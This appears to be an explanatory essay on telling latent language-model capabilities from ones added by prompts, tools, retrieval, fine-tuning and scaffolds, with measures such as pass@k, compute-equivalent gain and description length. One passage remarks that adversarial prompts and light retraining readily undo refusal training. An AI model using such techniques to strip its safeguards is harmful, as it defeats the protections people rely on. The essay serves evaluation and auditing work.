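# Eliciting What a Model Can Already Do and Adding What It Cannot

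## What does it mean to say that a model already has a capability?

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a trained language model already supports but does not show in ordinary use. Rewording a request is sometimes enough. Developers also connect models to software, give them documents and train them further, and some of these changes add abilities that the model lacked. Either way, an outside observer sees a product fail at a task one week and succeed the next. The difference matters for testing, because an earlier test of the model by itself could in principle have revealed the ability only if the model already had it.

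### Models, systems and augmentations

The *model* is only the trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, determine what it computes. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a language model is a single function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. They place even the procedure that picks a token from those scores outside the model.

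People always use a model as part of a *system*, which is the model together with everything it runs with, such as prompts, tools, documents, permissions and safeguards. A chat website is a system, and so is a coding assistant with access to a company's files. Two systems can share a model and differ widely in what they can do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, written at the London evaluation group Apollo Research) gives the example of a model with no skill at cyberattacks that may gain some when somebody puts the documentation for attack software into its prompt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, makes a similar point against laws that regulate models alone, arguing that capabilities and risks increasingly also come from the surrounding software and the computing power behind a system.

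An *augmentation* is any change after the main training that alters what the system can do. The kind that takes the fewest resources is a new prompt or a *scaffold* (also called a harness), which is a program that decides when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with its output. A *tool* is an outside program or device that the model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. *Retrieval* fetches documents and places them in the model's input. *Fine-tuning* is further training, either by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model.

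### The multiplication example

Finding the exact product of two 20-digit numbers by long multiplication takes 400 single-digit products, then a long addition with carries. The answer has 39 or 40 digits, and anyone with a computer can check it.

A model that must multiply two numbers without writing out any steps has to produce the leading digit first, although that digit depends on carries from the right, and it gets only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Small models start to fail while the numbers are still short. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products of numbers up to four digits long. The best model got 61% right overall, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6% right when both numbers had three digits. Many of the wrong answers were about the right size. Those from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average.

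Bigger models can do harder multiplication. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right. An informal check called *LLM Mental Math* used larger numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right in all five tries, up to two nine-digit numbers. Baherwani and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning before the answer, but reasoning may have been left on in the informal check, which could account for some of the perfect scores.

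Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is much harder than multiplying two nine-digit numbers. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, score the difficulty of a multiplication by counting the digits in both numbers and multiplying that count by the number of non-zero digits. 47 × 36 scores 16, and the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models they tested often had close to zero accuracy on problems scoring above 100. The multiplication of two nine-digit numbers in *LLM Mental Math* scores 324, so the newest models in that check had moved well beyond the older limit. Two 20-digit numbers without zeros score 1,600. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication and that every model failed at 15 digits.

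When the model writes out its working, each partial product becomes text that later steps can use, and no single step is hard. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes such a prompt for multiplying a four-digit number by a 20-digit one. The prompt spells out the method, asks for the list of partial products and then their sum, and forbids code. Slips then limit the model's accuracy. If each elementary operation goes wrong independently with probability *p*, as in a simple error model that Balter and colleagues describe, the chance of a correct answer after *N* operations is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a slip rate of 1%, the 16 digit products in a four-by-four-digit problem are all correct 85% of the time. The 400 digit products in a 20-by-20-digit problem are all correct less than 2% of the time, even before the additions. With one slip in 10,000, that rises to 96%. A model can therefore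 have the whole method and still almost never reach the answer. GPT-4 showed this pattern in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), where its accuracy with written steps fell from 77% to zero as the numbers grew.

A model with a Python interpreter only has to copy the numbers. It writes one line of code containing both, Python multiplies integers of any length exactly, and the model copies out the result without computing any of the 400 products itself. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial products often do this for large calculations. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, warn that some proprietary models that solve multi-digit multiplication may rely on a tool. A tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model used one.

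The system might instead retrieve a page that explains long multiplication with a worked example. If the model's training data covered the method many times, the page does little more than cue the model to use it. A weaker model could learn the method itself from the page. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example: a model that can add can gain the ability to multiply from a prompt that exhaustively explains and demonstrates the algorithm.

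A model can fail to learn a task from one kind of training and learn it from another. Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to multiply two four-digit numbers. When they showed it only questions and answers, it got under 1% right, and a larger 12-layer network did no better. They then trained the small network on examples with the working written out, removing a little more of it on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. That network got 100% right without writing any steps. With only questions and answers, the network had learned the outer digits of the answer and then stopped improving. It failed on the middle digits, which depend on many pairs of input digits at once. Adding the running sum at each position as an extra training target also got the network past this point, without any written working.

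### Three senses of "has"

Saying a model "has" the ability to multiply 20-digit numbers can mean that it does so by default, that it does so when given a simple cue, or that it could learn to.

A frontier model of mid-2026 with its tools and hidden reasoning switched off does not have the capability by default, since the evidence above suggests it would get the bare question wrong. Given the cue "write out every row before you add", it has the capability if its slip rate is low enough, and one slip in 10,000 is low enough. The cue gives no information about the two numbers and hardly any about the method. With suitable training, the model could probably learn the task.

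The default sense is too strict for anyone who wants to know what a model might do in other people's hands, because one sentence from a user can change whether the model counts as having a capability. The learning sense is too loose, because a network would count as having almost any capability if every training recipe and design were allowed. The small network of Bai and colleagues scored under 1% or 100% depending on how they trained it, so "could learn it" is a claim about a network and a training recipe together. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes another recipe, which trains a language model on small subtasks such as multiplying single digits and adding a carry. The network's design also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that 321 parameters are enough for multiplication when the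 network's layout follows the grid of digit products.

A model can also be said to have a capability if a cue that is easy to supply brings it out. This definition comes closest to what researchers mean by a *latent capability*, an ability that the weights support but that ordinary use does not show. The main difficulty is deciding which cues count as easy to supply. A one-line instruction does. A ten-page manual with worked examples may also count, since pasting it in takes little effort, but it might contain everything the model needed to learn the task.

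Researchers have not settled on a single definition of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success to exceed a threshold, so that lucky guesses do not count. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, so that one failure does not count against the model. Anwar and colleagues set out several other options. One states a capability together with its domain, as in "multiplies numbers of up to three digits", which fits the arithmetic evidence well. Another locates the capability in the network's internal computations, whether or not a given input triggers them. The network that Bai and colleagues trained is a rare case where researchers have traced such computations in some detail. It stores products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text and retrieves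 them when it produces each digit of the answer. Another option, borrowed from psychology, infers capabilities statistically as the hidden factors behind differences in test scores.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Philosophers have long suspected that "she can swim" means roughly "she would swim if she tried". Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models. Because a neural network may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, they replace trying with the weaker condition that the output is "best explained by its being directed at" the task. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions (such as a prompt and a way of choosing tokens), it reliably succeeds at the task whenever its output meets that condition.

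One behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task is to vary the question. The output should change when the question changes in ways that matter to the task, and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly replies 57, but it still replies 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add. An evaluator using this test runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that fail the test, and looks for any conditions under which the rest are reliably right.

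The analysis handles the first two versions of the multiplication example well. A direct answer that changes with the digits and comes within about 1% of the truth looks like a failed attempt. Telling the model to write out its working changes the background conditions so that attempts succeed more often, and because one good set of conditions is enough, the model counts as having the capability. The analysis also covers refusals. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it "tries" and doesn't change how often it succeeds when it does try. This would fit the ease with which adversarial prompts and light retraining undo such training. They admit that perfect refusal training would be a problem for their analysis. If no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it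 tried" might still be true. They suggest fixing this by counting only actions that the model has some real likelihood of performing.

On this view, fine-tuning produces a new model, and any success after fine-tuning is the new model's. That success can still be indirect evidence about the old model. If a tiny amount of computation, relative to the original training, is enough to bring out a skill, the skill was probably there already. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the amount required as a measure of how hard the skill is to elicit. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but an intervention that uses little computation can also add a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues point to a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's performance on a range of tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the computation used in its original training.

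Tools pose a further problem for the analysis. Harding and Sharadin count an external program that runs the model's code as part of the surroundings. There are therefore background conditions, such as having a Python interpreter attached, under which the model reliably returns correct products of 20-digit numbers. Its answers change when the digits change and stay the same when the user rephrases the question. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model can multiply 20-digit numbers and, by the same reasoning, can do whatever any program it can call will do for it.

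Harding and Sharadin's paper contains two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model, which would then have the ability, but one call to an interpreter is hardly complex. The second seems better. They already exclude prompts that contain the answer, because the model is then repeating the answer rather than solving the problem, and the same reasoning extends to tools. If the interpreter is rigged to return a wrong product and the model passes it on, relaying explains the model's output better than multiplying does. In that case, the weights demonstrably supply the ability to turn a question into code and copy 40 digits without error, which is a real ability but not the ability to multiply.

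### Apollo Research's capabilities and affordances

Sharkey and colleagues define a system's capabilities in terms of its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities available to it, such as an internet connection or permission to run code. Its *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current situation. A chatbot that is saved on a disk but hasn't been loaded has conversation as an absolute capability, but not as a contextual or reachable one.

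They also illustrate reachability with arithmetic. A system such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator to add them. Similarly, a system that makes too many slips to compute the 20-digit product without tools can reach it with a browser. If an interpreter is already attached, the product is a contextual capability. Reachability is the most useful of these ideas for an auditor because it covers the case where nobody gave the system a calculator but it could find one anyway. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want audits whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances.

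Prompts and retrieval databases sit on the other side of their line. They are parameters of the system, so changing them changes its absolute capabilities, while a new tool leaves absolute capabilities where they were and widens only the contextual and reachable ones. This seems to contradict Harding and Sharadin, for whom a better prompt leaves a model's capabilities alone. Most of the disagreement goes away once one asks whose capabilities are in question. Harding and Sharadin describe the weights, and Sharkey and colleagues describe the weights plus the text that steers them. (Their "system" is narrower than the usual one, since it leaves tools out.)

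In practice, the line between parameters and affordances is hard to draw. A plug-in usually comes with a prompt that teaches the model to use it, so installing it changes both. The definition of absolute capability is also very broad. If it allows any hypothetical affordance, including a calculator, then every system that could operate a calculator is absolutely capable of multiplying 20-digit numbers. The term therefore doesn't distinguish what the weights contribute from what the calculator does.

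So neither account settles whether an ability that appeared after an augmentation was there before it. Anwar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when a well-designed prompt or a little fine-tuning is used, it is unclear whether the procedure revealed an existing capability or induced a new one. Evaluators may therefore credit a model with already having an ability that the procedure gave it. They listed this as an open question and called for theoretical work on it, suggesting methods from information theory. They also listed as open the question of how to determine a model's share in what it achieves with tools, and suggested game theory for that. No accepted method existed for either problem. Any method for telling revealed from acquired abilities would need some measure of how much the augmentation itself supplied.

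### Information, computation and access

An augmentation can bring information, computation or access to the world, and often a mixture.

The information supplied to a model is easiest to see when it comes in a retrieved page. A page that states the product of two particular numbers answers one question, while a page that explains long multiplication is not much longer and covers every pair of 20-digit numbers, about 8 × 10^39 in all. The instruction "Show your working" supplies almost no information. Fine-tuning on examples also adds information, but stores it in the weights, where nobody can read it directly.

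Writing out steps mainly gives a model more computation, because the network runs again for each extra token. Training can sometimes make these extra runs unnecessary. By the end of its training, the network studied by Bai and colleagues did in two layers what had earlier taken lines of text. The interpreter also adds computation, but it works outside the model and doesn't make slips.

Unlike multiplication, checking today's price of copper, sending a payment or operating a laboratory robot requires a connection to something beyond the model's own text, however much the model has stored in its weights and however long it works. A single tool, such as a web browser, can let the system read documents the model never saw in training, use calculators, and place an order or post a message that somebody else will act on.

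## How can one measure whether an ability was latent or newly supplied?

Several research groups have tried to measure how much ability an augmentation supplies. The simplest method is to leave the augmentation out, let the model try a problem many times and record whether it ever succeeds. Another is to estimate how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. More recent work measures what it takes to bring an ability out, counted in trained parameters, bits learned from examples or program length.

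### Counting attempts

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, an evaluator collects *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the number *c* that are correct. The estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and the evaluator wants pass@3. There are 120 ways to pick 3 attempts from 10, and 56 ways to pick 3 from the 8 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Plugging the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 49%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages the estimates over all the problems.

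Giving a model many attempts makes its rare successes easier to detect. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts with one it solves once in 10,000. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% for the first problem and 2.5% for the second. In the multiplication example, the model that makes one slip per hundred digit products gets all 400 products right less than 2% of the time. Ignoring the additions, it has about a 99% chance of getting them all right at least once in 256 attempts.

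Evaluators often describe the same idea in terms of a model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. This strict definition is useless for language models because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, the last step of an ordinary network gives every token some positive probability. Every finite text is therefore in the support, including every correct proof and every correct product. Wu and colleagues instead set a threshold ε (epsilon) and define the *empirical support* as the set of correct outputs with a probability greater than ε. They usually work with whole questions, and call a question accessible if the model's total chance of answering it correctly exceeds ε. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* also applies a threshold, to solutions, in its proof that a code interpreter can enlarge a model's support.

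 That 2025 paper proves the result for some value of ε and some family of problems, not for every threshold.

In practice, evaluators estimate support from a limited number of attempts. If the true success rate on a question is *s*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, so evaluators will usually see no successes when *s* is far below 1/*n*. If all *n* attempts fail, they can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. For 256 attempts, that limit is about 1.2%, which is still high enough to matter to anyone who can make a few hundred attempts and recognise a correct answer.

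One good answer among 256 is of little use to someone who has no way to recognise it. Software can check some answers automatically, such as a program or the result of a multiplication.

Lucky guesses can make an absent ability look latent. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Somebody who guessed at random 4,096 times would have a 98% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Wu and colleagues use budgets of 4,096 and 8,192 attempts for most of their maths comparisons. Models don't guess uniformly, but checking only the final number doesn't distinguish a guess from a solution. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is a much safer test because the answer has about 40 digits, too many to guess by luck.

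A latent ability can also have a pass@k near zero. A model that must state the 40-digit product immediately will almost certainly fail every time, even if it would succeed when told to write out its working. Repeated sampling shows how the model's answers vary under one prompt, but it gives little evidence about how the model would perform under others.

Limits on answer length can also distort comparisons. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang compared a small model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, the original model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and the retrained one in 12.2%, and each unfinished answer counted as wrong. At 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. The original model overtook the retrained one at large *k* under the longest limit but not under the shortest. Such crossings are central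 evidence in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new, so even a routine setting such as the length limit can determine which side the data seem to support.

### Equivalent training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed measuring the benefit of an augmentation in terms of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's main training. They score a model with and without the augmentation, then estimate how much training compute a bare model would need to match the higher score. Dividing that amount by the original model's compute gives the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a bare model would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

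Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain from a technique. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned checker picked the one it rated highest. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that was fine-tuned but had no checker. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26. Training the checker took about 0.05% as much compute as the main training.

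The gain measures the size of an improvement, not whether the ability was latent or new. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks from telling a model to reason step by step, and more than 20 on several benchmarks for Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The step-by-step prompt adds almost no information, whereas the calculator does arithmetic that the weights may be unable to do.

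The measure also fails in the most interesting cases. If no bare model of any size can do a task, there is no amount of compute to put in the numerator. Davidson and colleagues therefore decline to give a figure for many scaffolds, because a bare language model cannot synthesise chemicals or play Minecraft at all. They suggest comparing one agent design with another instead.

A related problem is that when bigger models improve only slowly on a benchmark, a bare model would need a huge amount of extra training compute to match even a modest improvement, so the gain can become enormous. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, they extrapolated a gain of 1,700 on a hard maths benchmark, and 1.2 million when the system took a majority vote over many answers. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. The gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the system, which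 they list separately. Choosing among 100 solutions multiplied that compute by about 200.

### How few trained parameters are enough

If fine-tuning can produce an ability by changing only a handful of a model's parameters, the rest of the network must already have contained most of what the ability needs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) applies this reasoning by measuring how much of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning can be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families. The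 parameter counts are upper bounds, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) goes further by designing the parameters instead of picking them at random. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Even at its smallest setting, it trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris and colleagues build the corrections from the strongest directions in each matrix and from fixed random matrices, so only a few mixing numbers need training, and many layers can share them.

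With 13 such numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. The numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. Anyone with the original model, the fixed matrices and those 26 bytes can rebuild the trained model exactly. No general method for solving word problems fits into 26 bytes, so the method must have come from the original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

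It is less certain how much the 13 parameters improved the model. The paper's text gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76%, but a results table lists 76% for a smaller model and 88.2% for this one, against 91.8% for the version with 13 trained parameters. The harder benchmarks are more informative. Averaged over six maths tests, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the 13-parameter version 50.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 55.2%, so training 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

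The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning produced the 91%, while imitation of worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model must absorb under each method. Imitation rewards the model for reproducing every word of a solution, including words that don't affect whether the answer is right. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and nearly all of it concerns the answer. A researcher who tried only imitation would therefore greatly overestimate how much outside information the ability needed.

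The measurement also depends on the model's history. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its earlier training. If so, the ability would still be latent, but it might be closer to familiarity with one type of problem than to mathematical reasoning. Their experiments cover only maths.

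If training 13 parameters is enough to produce an ability, those parameters cannot have supplied much. Training 3 million parameters is much weaker evidence that the ability was new, because the number may reflect only the chosen method, and most of the capacity could sit unused.

### Bits learned from examples

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure information more directly. Their method applies to supervised fine-tuning, where each training example consists of a question and a correct label. Before training on an example, the model assigns some probability to its correct label. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits.

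In one illustration of the idea, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob one label at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, so a label the model gives high probability takes few bits and an unlikely one takes many. After each label, both train their copies in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the number of bits she sent equals the sum of the model's losses on each label just before it was trained on that label.

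Some of those bits taught the model nothing that lasts. Even after training, the model would need a certain number of bits per label on new questions from the same source. *Excess description length*, or EDL, subtracts that cost:

EDL = Σ [loss on each example before the update − final test loss]

Suppose two models answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits, and both end with a test loss of 0.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 84% on the correct answer. Their losses on eight training examples might be as follows.

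| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Model B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 10.75 |

The final test loss over eight examples comes to 8 × 0.25 = 2 bits. Model A therefore has an EDL of 2 bits and model B an EDL of 8.75 bits. The two models would score the same on tests before and after training, but their losses during training suggest that A only had to learn what kind of answer was expected, while B had to learn the subject.

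Donoway and colleagues use simplified examples to show what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random. If there are four equally likely options, encoding a label takes about 2 bits when the model first sees it, and encoding a new label still takes about 2 bits after training. After 1,000 examples, EDL is 2,000 − 2,000, or zero, even if the model has memorised the training set. EDL therefore excludes effort and rote learning that don't help with new questions. It can turn negative if training continues so long that predictions on new questions get worse.

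In another example, a model could follow any of eight rules, each of which gives a different answer to some question. A single label with the right answer provides 3 bits of information and identifies the rule. If the model can already apply that rule perfectly, it needs no further training, so a few bits can bring out an ability that would have taken far more to build.

Suppose an ability consists of *K* separate, equally common facts, and the model learns each one the first time it sees it. EDL per example first rises with the size of the training set, because each new fact helps with more of the test questions, and then falls as more of the examples repeat facts the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues calculate that the peak comes at about 1.79*K* examples, which would be about 179 for the 100 products of two single digits. They propose this early rise as a sign of teaching,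 and a steady fall from the start as a sign of elicitation.

Formatting can disturb the pattern. A model may have to learn to write "The answer is 12" where it would otherwise write "12", and it usually learns such a format quickly. The early bits then reflect the format more than the subject. The paper is inconsistent about how this affects EDL per example. In the main text, EDL per example falls at first while the model learns the format, but in the appendix's derivation, which assumes straight-line learning, it rises. The practical advice to score only the words that contain the answer, or to teach the format beforehand, is sound either way.

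The most persuasive evidence for the method comes from experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise from a companion paper. The researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then tested it on a task that used the skill. Training on the task had looked like teaching before the model learned the skill, but looked like elicitation afterwards, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The researchers knew which model had the skill because they had taught it, but nobody knows this about most abilities of a commercial model.

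EDL depends on how the training was set up. A learning rate that is too low makes losses fall more slowly, so model B in the table could be model A with badly chosen settings. EDL is also an average over the test questions. A new rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only 1% of them adds about 0.01 bits per example, so a narrow and dangerous skill might barely change the EDL on a broad test. The definition does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so EDL cannot measure how many bits the 13-parameter models absorbed.

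### The length of the shortest program

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in 2023. It holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Supporters pointed to models that could follow instructions after training on 1,000 examples, after changes to a few parameters, or with a good prompt alone. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides were not addressing the same claim because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

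Their own definition uses program length. For a task *T* and a target score δ (delta), the complexity C(*T*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. C(*T*|θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it when the program can also use a model's weights, θ (theta). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(*T*;θ) = C(*T*) − C(*T*|θ)

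One version of the hypothesis is then that a short program with access to a pre-trained model can do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on C(*T*|θ), so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short ones. Some of their programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and some contain the parameters of a small add-on to the network. They compress the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, much as Alice does with her labels. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and add-on parameters among the longest.

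The programs were small. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 78.4% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), more than half of it ordinary Python code, was enough to reach 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the three pre-trained models in the study scored above 29.6%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program. After pre-training it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. Pre-trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its maximum of 58.4%. After its developers' post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%. Neither post-trained model improved much with programs longer than about 10,000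 bits.

Pre-training made good performance possible, and post-training made it easy to reach. Part of the effect may come from the GSM8K training data that both developers had included in post-training. The rise in SmolLM3's best score is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis, because post-training seems to have changed more than the model's style. Whether an ability counts as latent depends on the version of the model one starts from. Bringing out the same skill might take gigabytes with the pre-trained weights but only one sentence with the released ones.

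### When a short program supplies the whole ability

These experiments don't establish how short a program must be to show that an ability was latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off, so they report whole curves of score against program length. A 151-kilobyte program can hold about 25,000 words of plain English, and more after compression, which is enough for a detailed manual on most subjects. It might therefore only point a model towards knowledge it already had, or it might contain a good deal of that knowledge itself. The 26-byte result is much less ambiguous, because a program that short can contain very little knowledge.

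When a task is simple, a very short addition can supply the whole ability. A 20-digit serial number takes only 67 bits to store, but a model that has never seen it cannot produce it reliably without those bits. A Python program of about 30 characters can multiply integers of any length without calling the model, so C(*T*|θ) for multiplication is tiny for every model, including one that cannot multiply at all.

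The difference I(*T*;θ) should correct for this, because C(*T*) is tiny too, and the model gets no credit for a task that was easy without it. But it overcorrects, because I(*T*;θ) can never exceed C(*T*), so even a network that multiplies flawlessly gets almost no credit. For harder tasks, such as answering word problems, nobody knows how to find the shortest program that works without a model, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot measure I(*T*;θ) directly.

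The measure has another weakness when programs can use tools. In these experiments, the length of a program doesn't include any of the Python libraries it loads. This is reasonable for the standard code that runs a language model, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. But if a library contains a strong chess engine, a program of a few lines can play chess very well, and the engine adds nothing to its measured length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the rule by moving their whole program into a library, and say they did not do so.

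Counting the library's code would fix the chess example, but it requires deciding which software belongs to the ordinary environment and which to the augmentation. Switching from one general-purpose computing environment to another is guaranteed to change every program length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as the tool itself, so the guarantee doesn't help here.

Program length also doesn't account for running time. A few lines of code can call a model repeatedly until a checker accepts the answer, and that code is the same length whether the model succeeds once in a trillion attempts or every other time. pass@k at least makes the number of attempts explicit. Program length also leaves out the computation needed to find a short program. In Morris and colleagues' training on GSM8K, each run used about 90,000 attempts at problems to find a few parameters. Once the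 resulting 26 bytes are published, other people can use them without repeating those attempts.

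## Do prompts and scaffolds only reveal what the model can do?

A scaffold can do more than reveal what a model can do, because it can also supply computation. Prompts and scaffolds leave the weights alone, and most contain no facts about the particular task. In their survey of AI agents, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) say that prompting can bring out latent capabilities but cannot supply missing knowledge. But a scaffold may call the model hundreds of times on one task, and the model can do things over hundreds of runs that it can't do in one. So if adding a scaffold turns failure into success, the model didn't necessarily have the ability all along.

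Many scaffolds also connect the model to search engines and other sources of outside content, which raise separate questions. Setting those sources aside at first makes it easier to see what a scaffold contributes.

### What a scaffold does, step by step

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as a loop around a model. At step *t*, the scaffold has a stored state *s*ₜ, which includes the history so far, any files and plans, and the remaining budget. Each round of the loop then has three parts:

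*c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ),  *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ),  (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The procedure *C* builds the model's input *c* from the state. The model π produces an output *a*, usually a request for an action. The procedure *U* carries out the action, collects the result *o* and updates the state. Another procedure checks whether to stop.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The scaffold puts the bug report in the model's input, and the model outputs a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. This continues until the model submits a repair or the budget runs out. Between calls, the model retains only what the scaffold puts back into its input.

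In ReAct, a common version of this loop, the model alternates between writing a short piece of reasoning and requesting an action. The loop's code is the same for every bug, so it contains no information about how to fix this one. But it adds computation and gives the model access to the task's files.

Some scaffolds also have the model write a plan before it acts, and include that plan in later calls. This takes some extra computation and keeps the unfinished steps in view, but it adds no outside information because the model wrote the plan itself. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. They tested it on simulated hospital work, including 24 browser tasks such as resolving an insurance denial. Without planning, GPT-OSS-120B stopped sooner on the browser tasks. Its median number of calls fell from 176.5 to 63, and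 its average score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored the same on these tasks with or without planning.

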